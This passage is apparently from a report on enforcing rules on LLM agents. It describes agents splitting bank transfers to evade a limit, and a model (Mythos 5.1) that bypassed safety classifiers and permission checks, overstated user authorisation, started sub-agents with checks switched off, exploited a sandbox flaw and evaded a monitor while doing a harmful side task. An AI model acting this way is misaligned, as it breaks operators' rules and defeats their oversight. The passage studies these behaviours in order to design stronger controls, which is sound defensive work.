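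How much this achieves depends on which actions the software checks. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) tested two older open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, in a simulated bank. The rules limited each transfer to $1,000 and prohibited splitting a larger payment to get around the limit. Llama never gave advice that broke the rules when it had no tools, but with a transfer tool it broke them or tried to in 63% of plain requests and 85% of requests that described the transfer ambiguously, for instance as an internal adjustment.

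In one example, the user asked the model to transfer $2,000. The model refused when it had no tools. With the tool, it tried to send the full amount when the software blocked violations, and it sent two payments of $1,000 when the software allowed violations. A check on the size of each transfer would stop the $2,000 transfer but miss the two smaller payments. To catch both, the software has to keep a running total across calls, as the state machines described earlier do.

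Blocking can also hide how often an agent tries to break a rule. On requests that required some arithmetic first, Llama attempted a prohibited transfer in 82% of cases with blocking on, and completed one in 41% of cases with blocking off. Yu and colleagues interpret the gap as evidence that looking only at outcomes underestimates the risk. But the two figures come from separate conditions, so the difference does not measure how many violations the block prevented. The result with blocking on is enough to support their conclusion, because an operator who looked only at completed transfers would see no violations, even though the agent attempted them in most cases. Logging blocked calls would reveal these attempts.

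Capable agents sometimes find ways around enforcement. During Anthropic's internal use of Mythos 5.1, monitoring caught rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it started sub-agents with permission checks switched off. An outside tester also saw it exploit a sandbox weakness to read files that should have been inaccessible. Anthropic rated this low in severity. In the workarounds seen during internal use, the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own.

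Workarounds made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions. But if each completion carried an independent 0.01% risk, about 2% of runs with 200 completions would include at least one. The details suggest three ways to strengthen enforcement. The agent should not be able to change the permissions of the sub-agents it starts, a broken check should block the action, and records of approval should come directly from the user, not from the agent's account of what the user said.

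Some outside controls are models, and they are less dependable than a fixed permission. In one test, Anthropic instructed Mythos 5.1 to complete a harmful side task alongside an ordinary one without making a monitor, Claude Opus 4.8, suspicious. Mythos succeeded in 16% to 17% of attempts, even though the monitor could read its reasoning. The testers had searched for the prompts that produced the most stealth, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary use. But a monitor that can miss one deliberate attempt in six should not be the only safeguard against a serious action.

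Strict enforcement can also make an agent less useful, as Palumbo and colleagues found with one of their policies. Some rules also have no reliable check. Software can verify which folder a file is in, but not whether a summary is honest or whether advice suits a client. For rules like these, a company has to rely on prompts, steering vectors, monitors or human review, or limit what the agent can do with its output.

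Prompts and vectors can also support enforcement by reducing how often the agent tries to get around it. Suppose each attempt to escape a sandbox has a 0.1% chance of success. An agent that makes 50 independent attempts per run would escape in 4.9% of runs, compared with 0.1% if it made one attempt. An agent that tries a new route after each failure could escape more often than this calculation suggests, so an operator might pause the run for human review after a few blocked attempts.
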